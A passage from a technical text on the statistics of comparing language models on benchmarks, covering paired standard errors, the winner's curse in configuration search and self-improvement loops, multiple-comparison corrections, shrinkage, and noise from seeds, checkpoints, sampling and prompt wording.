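The choice of subjects adds less error to a comparison of two configurations, because the difficulty that a subject poses for both cancels out. The added error depends on how much the true gain varies between subjects. If a modification helps every subject about equally, the choice of subjects adds almost nothing. If its true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, the paired standard error of the macro-average rises from 0.32 to 0.51 points, and the threshold for significance rises from 0.64 to about 1.0. Researchers can estimate the standard error from both sources by dividing the standard deviation of the 57 observed gains by √57.

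Gains can vary a great deal between tasks when the models are unrelated. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) gave four models the same question-answering benchmark in several languages. A model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, while the error within a language averaged about 1 point. Comparing models on the same languages did not remove this variation. One model led another by 20.4 points in Hindi but trailed it by 6.4 points in German. Sälevä and colleagues therefore recommend resampling the tasks as well as the questions when calculating an interval for the average.

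Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make a similar argument about benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks of many steps. They treat each benchmark as a draw from a wider set. Apart from some terms for the software that connects a model to its tools, their error formula for n_b benchmarks with n_i tasks each has this form:

error variance = B²/n_b + T²/(n_b × n_i)

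B measures how much the models' relative strengths change from one benchmark to another, and T how much they change from task to task within a benchmark. Extra tasks reduce only the second term. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. (Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models.)

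This is a good argument for breadth, but it conflicts with the advice to avoid small, noisy benchmarks. The better choice depends on the models being compared. Models from different developers often have different strengths, so B is large and a broad suite is worth the extra question noise. A model and a slightly modified copy probably have nearly the same strengths, so T matters more and a large test is better.

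The error also depends on the claim. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy applies to subjects as well as questions. If we claim that a version scores higher across MMLU's 57 subjects, we treat those subjects as fixed. If we claim that it knows more about academic subjects in general, we treat them as examples, though they are not a random sample. MMLU has both high-school and college versions of biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics, so it covers fewer than 57 separate fields, and dividing by √57 somewhat understates the error. Lin and colleagues partly allow for this overlap by grouping the subjects into the four domains, but acknowledge that the domains are coarse.

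### Finding out what moved an average

A suite average can rise because the model improved at most tasks or because one small task jumped. Here is an invented suite of five equally weighted tasks:

| Questions in task | Change in right answers | Change in score | Average gain without this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6 | +6.0 points | +0.03 points |
| 1,000 | +3 | +0.3 points | +1.45 points |
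| 1,500 | −3 | −0.2 points | +1.58 points |
| 5,000 | +5 | +0.1 points | +1.50 points |
| 10,000 | −10 | −0.1 points | +1.55 points |

The average rises by 1.22 points, although the modified model answers only one more of the 17,600 questions correctly. Listing the change in each task makes this obvious, especially alongside the task's number of questions. If 10% of the answers changed in each task, the paired standard error of the average would be 0.69 points, nearly all of it from the smallest task.

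The last column shows the average gain with each task left out in turn. The gain nearly disappears without the smallest task, so it comes almost entirely from that task. Removing the task with the largest gain always lowers the average, so it's best to report the result of leaving out each task and look for one with an outsized effect. Researchers can reasonably exclude a noisy task, but they should decide before they see the scores.

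*DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, recomputed its ranking with each topic removed in turn. At least 26 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order each time. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models, which the original ranking had barely separated. The broad ranking therefore does not depend on any one topic, but this check cannot settle the order of two nearly tied models.

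Another simple check is to count how many tasks rose and how many fell, then apply the sign test to tasks instead of questions. If there are no ties, at least 13 of 16 tasks must rise for a p-value below 0.05, or at least 37 of MMLU's 57 subjects. With only five tasks, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if all of them rise.

The count ignores the size of each change, so a single extreme result can't distort it, but it also misses real gains confined to a few tasks. A model with extra training in mathematics might improve in five subjects and stay the same in the other 52. The combined result for those five subjects is then the better test, provided the researchers named them in advance. Anyone who looks through 57 subjects for the largest gain will usually find an impressive one by chance.

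### Combining z-scores across benchmarks

Wang proposes a way to combine evidence from benchmarks of different sizes. First, divide the gain on each benchmark by its paired standard error to get a z-score. If the modification has no effect, each z-score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the size of the benchmark. Then choose a weight w_i for each benchmark and calculate:

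combined z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)/√(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The denominator brings the standard deviation back to 1, so a combined z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Miller's two invented models provide an example with three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Lead of the first model | Paired standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | 0.7 points | +3.57 |
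| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | 2.1 points | −1.48 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 points | 1.7 points | −1.59 |

With equal weights, the combined z is (3.57 − 1.48 − 1.59)/√3 = 0.29, which is no evidence of an overall difference. Weighting each benchmark by the square root of its number of questions gives each question equal weight and a combined z of 1.76. The plain average of the three leads is −1.1 points, in favour of the second model. Taking this average is equivalent to using each benchmark's standard error as its weight in the same formula, so the noisiest benchmark counts most.

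| Weight for each z-score | Combined z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard error (the plain average) | −1.18 | 0.24 |
| 1 (equal task weights) | +0.29 | 0.77 |
| √questions (equal question weights) | +1.76 | 0.08 |
| √questions, with each MGSM question counted once for all its languages | +2.83 | 0.005 |

The last row differs from the one above it only in counting MGSM as 250 questions instead of 2,500, yet that change turns a doubtful lead into a highly significant one. Researchers need to choose the weights before seeing the scores, because choosing them afterward could let them support almost any conclusion here.

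Weighting every question equally amounts to pooling all the questions. This gives the most statistical power if every question tests the same ability and a better model gains about the same number of points on each benchmark. It suits sets of similar questions, such as MMLU's chemistry subjects, but not a mixture of mathematics and programming. Weighting every task equally treats each benchmark as equally important evidence about possibly different abilities. It works best when an improvement should be about equally clear on every benchmark, which requires a larger gain in points on the small ones.

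Wang recommends starting with equal task weights and adjusting them for how much each benchmark matters to the person making the decision. Wang also suggests checking whether the separate z-scores agree before combining them. In Miller's example they disagree, since the first model is clearly better at MATH and may be worse at the other two benchmarks. A single combined figure would hide this disagreement, and a developer choosing between the models would do better to decide which of the three abilities matters most.

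## Theory: why the best of many results is overstated

The engineer's version that scored 55 in chemistry was the best of forty. The highest of forty noisy scores tends to be too high, even when each score is a fair estimate on its own. This tendency is called the winner's curse.

### How choosing the highest score favours luck

A measured score is a configuration's true score plus an error. If the engineer picks a configuration before seeing any results, its error averages zero over all the sets of questions the test could have used. If the engineer picks the one with the highest score, its error averages above zero. A configuration can come first because it is better or because the questions happened to suit it, and usually both are true. If all forty configurations have the same true score, the winner is the one with the largest error.

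Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem for companies that choose between projects by their estimated value. A manager who always picks the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates have no bias. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project, and its true value is no higher. So its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the error for the truly best project, which averages zero.

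The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bid usually comes from the company that overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) treats the auction and the choice of a model by its test score as two forms of the same calculation.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article and found that all but two still used an evaluation method open to the curse. Some of those papers chose a policy on one part of their data and evaluated it on the other. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data this way removes the curse only if the estimates are unbiased, and these came from imperfect models of what would have happened under other decisions. A benchmark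 score is a direct count of right answers, so it doesn't have that problem, and retesting on fresh questions of the same kind removes the curse.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values one standard error apart and reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard errors. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they found an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. The option with the highest estimate was truly the best 73% of the time. On a 100-question subject with a standard error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring of three configurations spaced this way would score, on average, about 1.7 points above its true accuracy.

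### A hundred modifications that do nothing

Suppose K configurations have the same true score, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the highest score then overstates the true score by m_K standard errors, where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m_K grows slowly with K.

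The table applies this to modifications that change 10% of answers but give no true gain. The paired standard error is 3.16 points on a 100-question subject and 0.27 points on the full MMLU.

| Modifications tried | m_K | Best apparent gain, 100 questions | Best apparent gain, full MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 points | 0.41 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.8 points | 0.58 points |
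| 100 | 2.51 | 7.9 points | 0.67 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.2 points | 0.86 points |

The best of a hundred useless modifications therefore looks about 8 points better than the original in college chemistry, and the worst about 8 points worse. The engineer's best of forty gained 5 points, less than the 6.8 points that luck alone would produce on average. Under these assumptions, at least one of forty useless modifications would gain 5 points or more about 96% of the time.

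Using the full MMLU makes the false gain much smaller but no less likely to look significant. A single modification needs a gain of about 0.52 points on the full MMLU to pass the usual 5% test. The best of a hundred useless modifications passes about 92% of the time, because adding questions doesn't correct for having tried the other 99.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues prove in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) that the overstatement among equally good models is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. They estimate that it inflates the top scores on 14 leaderboards by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The engineer would need about 25,000 questions, nearly twice as many as MMLU has, to reduce the expected overstatement for the best of a hundred results to half a point.

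### Errors that the configurations share

The table treats the errors as independent, which usually exaggerates the problem. Each gain is a modified version's score minus the original model's score, so all hundred gains contain the original's error. If the questions happen to suit the original badly, every modification looks better by the same amount. This shared error has no influence on which modification comes first. Only the remaining error, specific to each modification, is subject to selection:

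expected overstatement = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m_K

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in two gains, which depends on how often the modified versions disagree with each other. The errors would be independent only if any two versions gave different results on about 20 of the 100 questions, twice the number on which each differs from the original. If they differ on only 10, ρ is 0.5. The best of a hundred versions then looks 5.6 points better instead of 7.9 on the small subject, and 0.47 instead of 0.67 on the full MMLU.

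A correlation near 0.5 between errors is realistic. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each rewrite rather than shared. Near-copies would share even more of their error.

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared eight configurations of one Qwen model on MMLU-Pro. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the true score of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. A bell-curve calculation that allowed for correlations between the configurations' errors predicted almost exactly this excess. When each configuration instead answered its own 8 questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Having an eighth as many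 questions would by itself make the errors about 2.8 times as large, which explains much but not all of the sixfold increase.

The shared error averages zero over many searches, but it can mislead in any one. In the example with ρ = 0.5, its standard deviation is 2.2 points on the 100-question subject, so an unlucky score for the original could easily make all the modifications look two points better than they are.

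### Searching through the subjects

Researchers can also search for a gain among subjects. Suppose a single modification has no effect, and a researcher tests it separately in each of MMLU's 57 subjects at the 5% level. The researcher should expect 57 × 0.05, or about 2.9, false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95%. Roughly half of the false findings would be gains, so typically one or two subjects would appear to improve.

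The exact sign test gives somewhat fewer false positives, because its p-values can take only certain values. With ten discordant questions, for example, its false-positive rate is 2.1% instead of 5%.

Searching over configurations and subjects together overstates the best gain even more. Testing 100 modifications on ten 100-question subjects produces 1,000 results. If none of the modifications works and the errors are independent, the largest measured gain will be about 10 points.

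The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each subject needs a p-value below 0.05/57, or 0.00088. The chance of any false finding can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent. But this standard is very hard to meet in a small subject. Even if every changed answer is an improvement, at least 12 must change, because 11 improvements out of 11 give a p-value of 0.00098. If a modification changes only ten answers in college chemistry, no result can pass. In professional law, with 1,534 questions and 10% of answers changed, the correction raises the smallest significant gain from about 1.6 points to 2.7.

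The same correction applies to the engineer's 40 modifications. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. Detecting a gain of a given size with the same reliability then takes about 2.1 times as many questions.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, the rank times 0.05/57. The researcher finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented case in which the other 52 subjects have p-values above 0.05:

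| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted by Bonferroni | Accepted by Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0035 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0044 | No | No |

Without a correction, all five would count. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false findings among accepted results at or below 5%, rather than limiting the chance of any false finding. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies it to 166 tests, of which 77 pass. About four of the 77 could be false, and the method can't identify which. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The paper describes such dependence as plausible for its tests because they share questions and models.

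Both corrections miss many real effects in small tests. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Bonferroni produced a false finding only 2.6% of the time with 100 right-or-wrong questions, about half the rate it allows. But across all sample sizes, it detected the best option's real advantage only 21% of the time.

Correcting the p-value also doesn't correct the measured gain. If a modification truly adds 2 points in a 100-question subject, it passes the ordinary test only if the measured gain is at least 6 points, and the Bonferroni test only if it is at least 12. The real gains that pass are therefore the ones most overstated by chance.

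### Estimating the winner's true gain

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically by combining it with a prior expectation. They use hierarchical Bayesian methods, which estimate all the options together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar analysis that its author co-wrote a year after theirs, using the same kind of methods. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from. An engineer who has tried many similar configurations can estimate it from their scores.

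The method is called shrinkage, because it pulls each measured gain towards the average. Suppose the engineer's forty gains average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, for a variance of 6.25. To find out how much of this is noise, the engineer checks how often the modified versions disagree with each other. If two of them typically give different results on 10 of the 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a noise variance of 10, and each contributes half of that, or 5. The other 1.25 is an estimate of the real variation. Reliability is the real share of the variance, 1.25/6.25, or 0.2. The estimate for the winner is then:

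estimated true gain = average gain + reliability × (measured gain − average gain) = 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 point

So the best guess is that the version scoring 55 is about one point better than the original. This guess is rough because a variance estimated from only forty gains is uncertain by about 1.4, so the real variation could easily be zero. The average gain also contains the original model's error, which shrinkage does not remove.

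The engineer can still reasonably pick the winner. All forty gains shrink by the same proportion, so the winner still has the largest expected gain, though it is much smaller than the measured one. The order can change when the tests differ in size. Suppose a modification's true gains vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of zero, and 10% of answers change. A measured gain of 5 points in a 100-question subject then shrinks to 1.4, while a gain of 3 points in professional law shrinks only to 2.6.

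### Repeated selection in self-improvement loops

Some systems repeat the engineer's search automatically. A language model proposes changes to its own instructions or software, scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang's October 2026 paper examines how the winner's curse affects these loops.

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, Qwen models rewrote the instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop chose between them using 16, 64 or 256 questions, called the selection set. Hu and Tang also used a confirmation set of 600 questions that played no part in the choice.

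They split the expected overstatement of the best new version into two parts:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × σ × m_K + average shared error

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round. The first part is the exaggeration that shrinkage corrects, and Arbuzov derives an equivalent formula. With the engineer's figures and four candidates, the first part is 0.8 × 2.5 × 1.03, or about 2.1 points. The second part comes from the current version's error and averages zero on fresh questions.

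The overstatement grows if the loop keeps only changes with a positive measured gain and most changes are harmful. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by one standard error, or 3.2 points on 100 questions. The loop keeps it only if luck adds more than 3.2 points, which happens 16% of the time. Luck then adds 4.8 points on average, so the loop records a gain of about 1.7 points even though true accuracy falls by 3.2 points.

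Most proposals in the experiments were indeed harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The model predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3, but was off by several points for some individual tasks.

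Repeating the process can make a system steadily worse while its records show only gains. Hu and Tang prove this for a simple case in which every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions. If each accepted change makes the system one point worse and the loop accepts a change in half of its rounds, the system loses 10 points in 20 rounds, and all 10 changes are recorded as gains.

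Most real loops reuse the same questions, so a current version that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score, and a new version has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 questions, changes accepted after an earlier success were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. The errors still accumulated, and after 11 to 20 rounds the current version's score was inflated relative to the starting instruction by 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 points with 256. Hu and Tang could not establish whether lock-in also blocks real improvements.

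They then tested stricter rules for accepting a change. The table shows the average true change in accuracy per decision when each decision used freshly drawn questions:

| Rule | Accepts the best new version if | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | it beats the current version at all | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| Sign test | its one-sided p-value is at most 0.05 | +0.06 points | +0.49 points |
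| PACE | a running test finds enough evidence, question by question | +0.02 points | +0.43 points |
| Select-then-confirm | it wins on half of the questions and beats the current version on the rest | +0.06 points | +0.55 points |
| Shrinkage | its measured gain and its estimated true gain are both positive | +0.28 points | +0.66 points |

The shrinkage rule takes its prior from a separate pilot run. Its average covers six of the seven settings used for the other rules. With 16 questions, it did clearly better than the greedy rule, mainly because it accepted fewer changes.

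That advantage disappeared over complete runs with reused questions. In a pre-registered study with 16 selection questions, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the sign test finished 7.4 points below the greedy rule for one model size and 12.3 points below for the other. It accepted 3 changes in 32 runs, while the greedy rule accepted 69. Some of the early changes on TREC were large real improvements, and a test on 16 questions was too weak to detect them. On Banking77, where few changes helped, accepting no changes did about as well as anything else.

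The greedy rule's own scores were still inflated, exceeding accuracy on the confirmation set by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 questions, its reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5.

Hu and Tang also tried to correct the reported gains after the fact. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. Shrinkage reduced this average bias to 0.7 points, but individual estimates were still typically off by 10.7 points because it did not remove errors shared by all candidates. Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The average true gain was 6.2 points, so even this check was too imprecise to confirm a typical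 improvement.

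## Experiments that repeat a measurement and let only chance vary

Most of the error estimates so far come from formulas, but researchers can also measure part of the error directly. They keep the model's design, training data and anything else that should affect its ability the same. Then they vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the order of the training documents, which late checkpoint is scored, the wording of the prompt or the sampled answer, and measure how much the score changes. If two copies of the same configuration often end up two points apart, a one-point gain for a modified version is weak evidence that the modification helps.

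### Training the same model ten times

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, changing only the initialisation seed, which sets the parameters' random starting values. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested all 210 on 13 benchmarks. The study also included other models, for a total of more than 280.

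At each stage of training, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten models' scores, then averaged it over the 21 stages. The table compares this seed noise with the ordinary standard error of one score, which is their 95% margin divided by 1.96:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points | 4.2 points |
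| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points | 2.0 points |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 points | 0.37 points |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 points | 0.40 points |

COPA has as many questions as college chemistry. Two training runs that differ only in their seed would typically score about 3 points apart on COPA (√2 × 2.15).

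The two MMLU rows use the same questions. In the standard version, the prompt lists the four options and the model chooses a letter. In the cloze version, the prompt leaves out the list, and the model's answer is the option whose text it rates most probable as a continuation. The ten models were still guessing on the standard version, where two of them picked at random would differ by more than a point about one time in five. On the cloze version, that would happen about one time in 750.

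The cloze scores also rose much more steadily during training. Madaan and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between a checkpoint's score and its place in the training run, where 1 means the score rose from each checkpoint to the next. The correlation was 0.95 for the cloze version and 0.09 for the standard one, so they recommend the cloze version for comparing small models early in training. It is less suitable for measuring what a strong model can do, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on standard MMLU but only 60.6% on the cloze version.

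Madaan and colleagues note that seed noise is generally well below the 95% margin. On standard MMLU, however, it is larger than the standard error, which is a fairer comparison. This could not happen if the seed affected each answer independently, so the seed must have changed many answers together. A plausible reason is that a guessing model tends to favour one letter, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. A seed can also make a model slightly better or worse overall. Adding questions averages out independent changes but not a change in the model itself.

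### Late checkpoints as a cheap substitute

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to measure noise, because few researchers can afford to train a model ten times. They trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initialisation seeds and ten with different orders of the training data, and evaluated them throughout training.

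Scores can move noticeably even within one training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points, or about 20 questions. A researcher who reported the best checkpoint's score instead of the average would therefore gain nearly a point without improving the model.

Benchmarks with noisy late checkpoints were usually noisy in other ways too. Across benchmarks, the noise in the last checkpoints predicted the noise from initialisation seeds with an R² of 0.82, the noise from data order with an R² of 0.86 and the noise over the whole training run with an R² of 0.95. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.) Researchers can therefore use the last few checkpoints of one run to identify noisy benchmarks without extra training. But the different kinds of noise can be highly correlated without being the same size, so repeated training is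 still necessary when the exact margin matters.

Low noise alone doesn't make a benchmark useful, because every model might get about the same score. Madaan and colleagues had divided one model's average score by the standard deviation between seeds, which rewards a benchmark for being easy. Heineman and colleagues instead compare the noise with the spread between different models:

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoint scores / their mean

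signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean model score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

In one set of small models, for example, the signal was 0.056 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 0.054 on MMLU. The noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio was more than twice as high.

To find out whether the ratio matters in practice, they used models trained on 25 different datasets. A developer often trains a small model on each dataset and uses the results to choose one for a large model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and tossing a coin would get half of them right. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained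 little. (Heineman and colleagues also use the ratio to select subsets of a benchmark.)

Averaging a model's last few checkpoint scores takes little extra work and removes some of the noise, but not enough to make a weak comparison reliable. When models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion, averaging raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more of the 300 model pairs ranked correctly. The effect on individual benchmarks was usually smaller. Decision accuracy on MMLU rose only from 91.5% to 91.6%, and it fell slightly on five of the 16 knowledge benchmarks listed separately.

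These figures use bits per byte instead of accuracy. Bits per byte measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, so it can show a small improvement even if no answer changes from wrong to right. Switching to it made a larger difference, raising decision accuracy for small models (150 million parameters) from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-task average and from 89.0% to 92.0% on MMLU.

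At the 32-billion-parameter scale, the 30-task average was less dependable than MMLU alone, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.9 compared with 5.2. One possible reason is that a checkpoint can do better or worse on many tasks at once. Averaging across tasks partly cancels errors from the choice of questions, but it does not cancel these shared changes.

### Measuring question noise and answer noise separately

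Repeated training shows how much a model's score varies on one set of questions. Wang also estimated how much it would vary on another set, using millions of question-by-question results. For a paired comparison, the total variance has two parts:

variance of the difference = question variance + answer variance

The question variance measures how much the average gap between the two models changes from question to question, and the answer variance measures how much the gap on the same question changes from run to run. Wang calculated both for pairs of models with similar scores. The data for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, included about 1,000 answers per problem from each model.

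Wang found that, with one answer per question, the total paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of a single score p, √(p(1 − p)/N). The paired standard error is also approximately √(d/N), where d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so d is usually about p(1 − p). Two models that each score 70% would then give different results on about 21% of questions.

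A simple model explains the figure. Suppose each question has its own chance u of a right answer, the same for both models. The probability that one model is right and the other wrong is then 2u(1 − u). If u were 0.7 for every question, this would be 42%. But models get many questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so they seldom disagree on those. Wang found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most questions near 0 or 1, fits the data well. Averaged over this distribution, the chance of disagreement is p(1 − p), or 21% when p is 0.7.

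The rule helps readers who have only two published scores. For two models near 70% on the full MMLU, it gives a paired standard error of 0.39 points and a significance threshold of about 0.76 points, compared with 1.1 points under the unpaired formula. A model and a lightly modified copy may disagree on far fewer than 21% of questions, which would lower the threshold further.

The rule fails on MMLU when models are close to guessing. Wang found that the results of such models differ about as often as if they were independent. For two models at 25% accuracy, this means that one is right and the other wrong on 37.5% of questions, and the threshold is about one point on the full test.

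Wang's other main finding is that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, it was about twice as large between different finished models. Pairing removes much of the question noise, but each model still draws its answers separately. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore help a great deal. Wang illustrates this with two typical models that each solve half of HumanEval's 164 problems:

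| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Even with the best method, a one-point gain is well within the noise on a benchmark of this size. The balance between answer noise and question noise also depends on the temperature, which sets how randomly a model answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore made repeated scores steadier without making the comparison more precise.

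*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose the number of repeats, based on Miller's formulas. It suggests a pilot run with 100 questions and ten answers to each. More repeats are worthwhile until the average variance in score across answers to the same question, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between questions' average scores.

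Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang describes two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Enough repeats would show that the second is better on average. But if each model gave its most common answer after many attempts, both would score close to 100%, so a developer who plans to use majority voting would gain nothing from choosing the second model.

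### Rewording the prompt

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a score even when the question stays the same. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find how many versions of a prompt are enough. They call an evaluation reliable if, with at least 90% probability, its average is within one point of the average over all equivalent prompts. They require the same of the variance. They test one model on 100 versions, then draw smaller groups at random to see how large a group must be to be reliable.

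For MMLU, they used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and varied the instructions, the order of the options, the labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the characters between options. The answer depended heavily on the model. For four of the five main models, the standard deviation between versions was about 1.4 points or less, but for the fifth it was about 5.6 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the number of versions needed for the average is:

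number of versions = (1.645 × standard deviation in points)²

This gives about six versions for a standard deviation of 1.4 points and more than eighty for one of 5.6. Adding questions wouldn't reduce the number of versions much, because a new layout can raise or lower the scores on many questions at once.

One remedy is to give each question its own randomly chosen prompt settings, so that these effects partly cancel within a single run. *Instance-level Randomization* (2025) reports that averaging several such runs is about as stable as earlier methods and takes less than half the computation.

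*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger changes, including typing errors, deleted words and stray quotation marks. Using a split similar to Wang's, it attributed more than half of the variance in MMLU results to the form of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the questions. Each version was tested only once, so this share includes ordinary answer noise and is an upper bound. A single change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though this figure counts even swaps between two nearly tied models.

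Many of these changes make the text harder to read rather than just rewording it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst typing or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, but the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points with the worst paraphrase. Ordinary differences in prompt wording may therefore change an MMLU score by much less than the headline figures, but this depends on the model.

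Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less between templates when a language model judged the answers than when a program required an exact match or compared probabilities. The models may therefore understand reworded questions better than their scores suggest. But comparing probabilities is the usual way to score MMLU, so this source of error still affects published results.

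The engineer could use rewording as a control by testing the original model with forty neutral rewordings. If the model's best chemistry score is also 55, there is little reason to think the best of the forty modifications produced a real gain. The control works best if the rewordings change about as many answers as the modifications do.

### Why repeated runs can hide question noise

All these repetitions use the same questions, so none directly shows question noise. *GIM* (2026) reports five runs of each configuration on a benchmark of 820 questions. The scores varied little between runs, and one run would have produced almost the same leaderboard as five. That is good evidence of low answer noise, but it doesn't show whether another 820 questions would produce the same order.

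Error bars based only on repeated runs also leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 computer tasks, for measuring only answer noise. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks could easily matter more than variation between runs.

The same problem affects training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. An unusually favourable set of questions could raise one model's whole curve above another's, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. A gap that lasts for many checkpoints may therefore still be due to chance.

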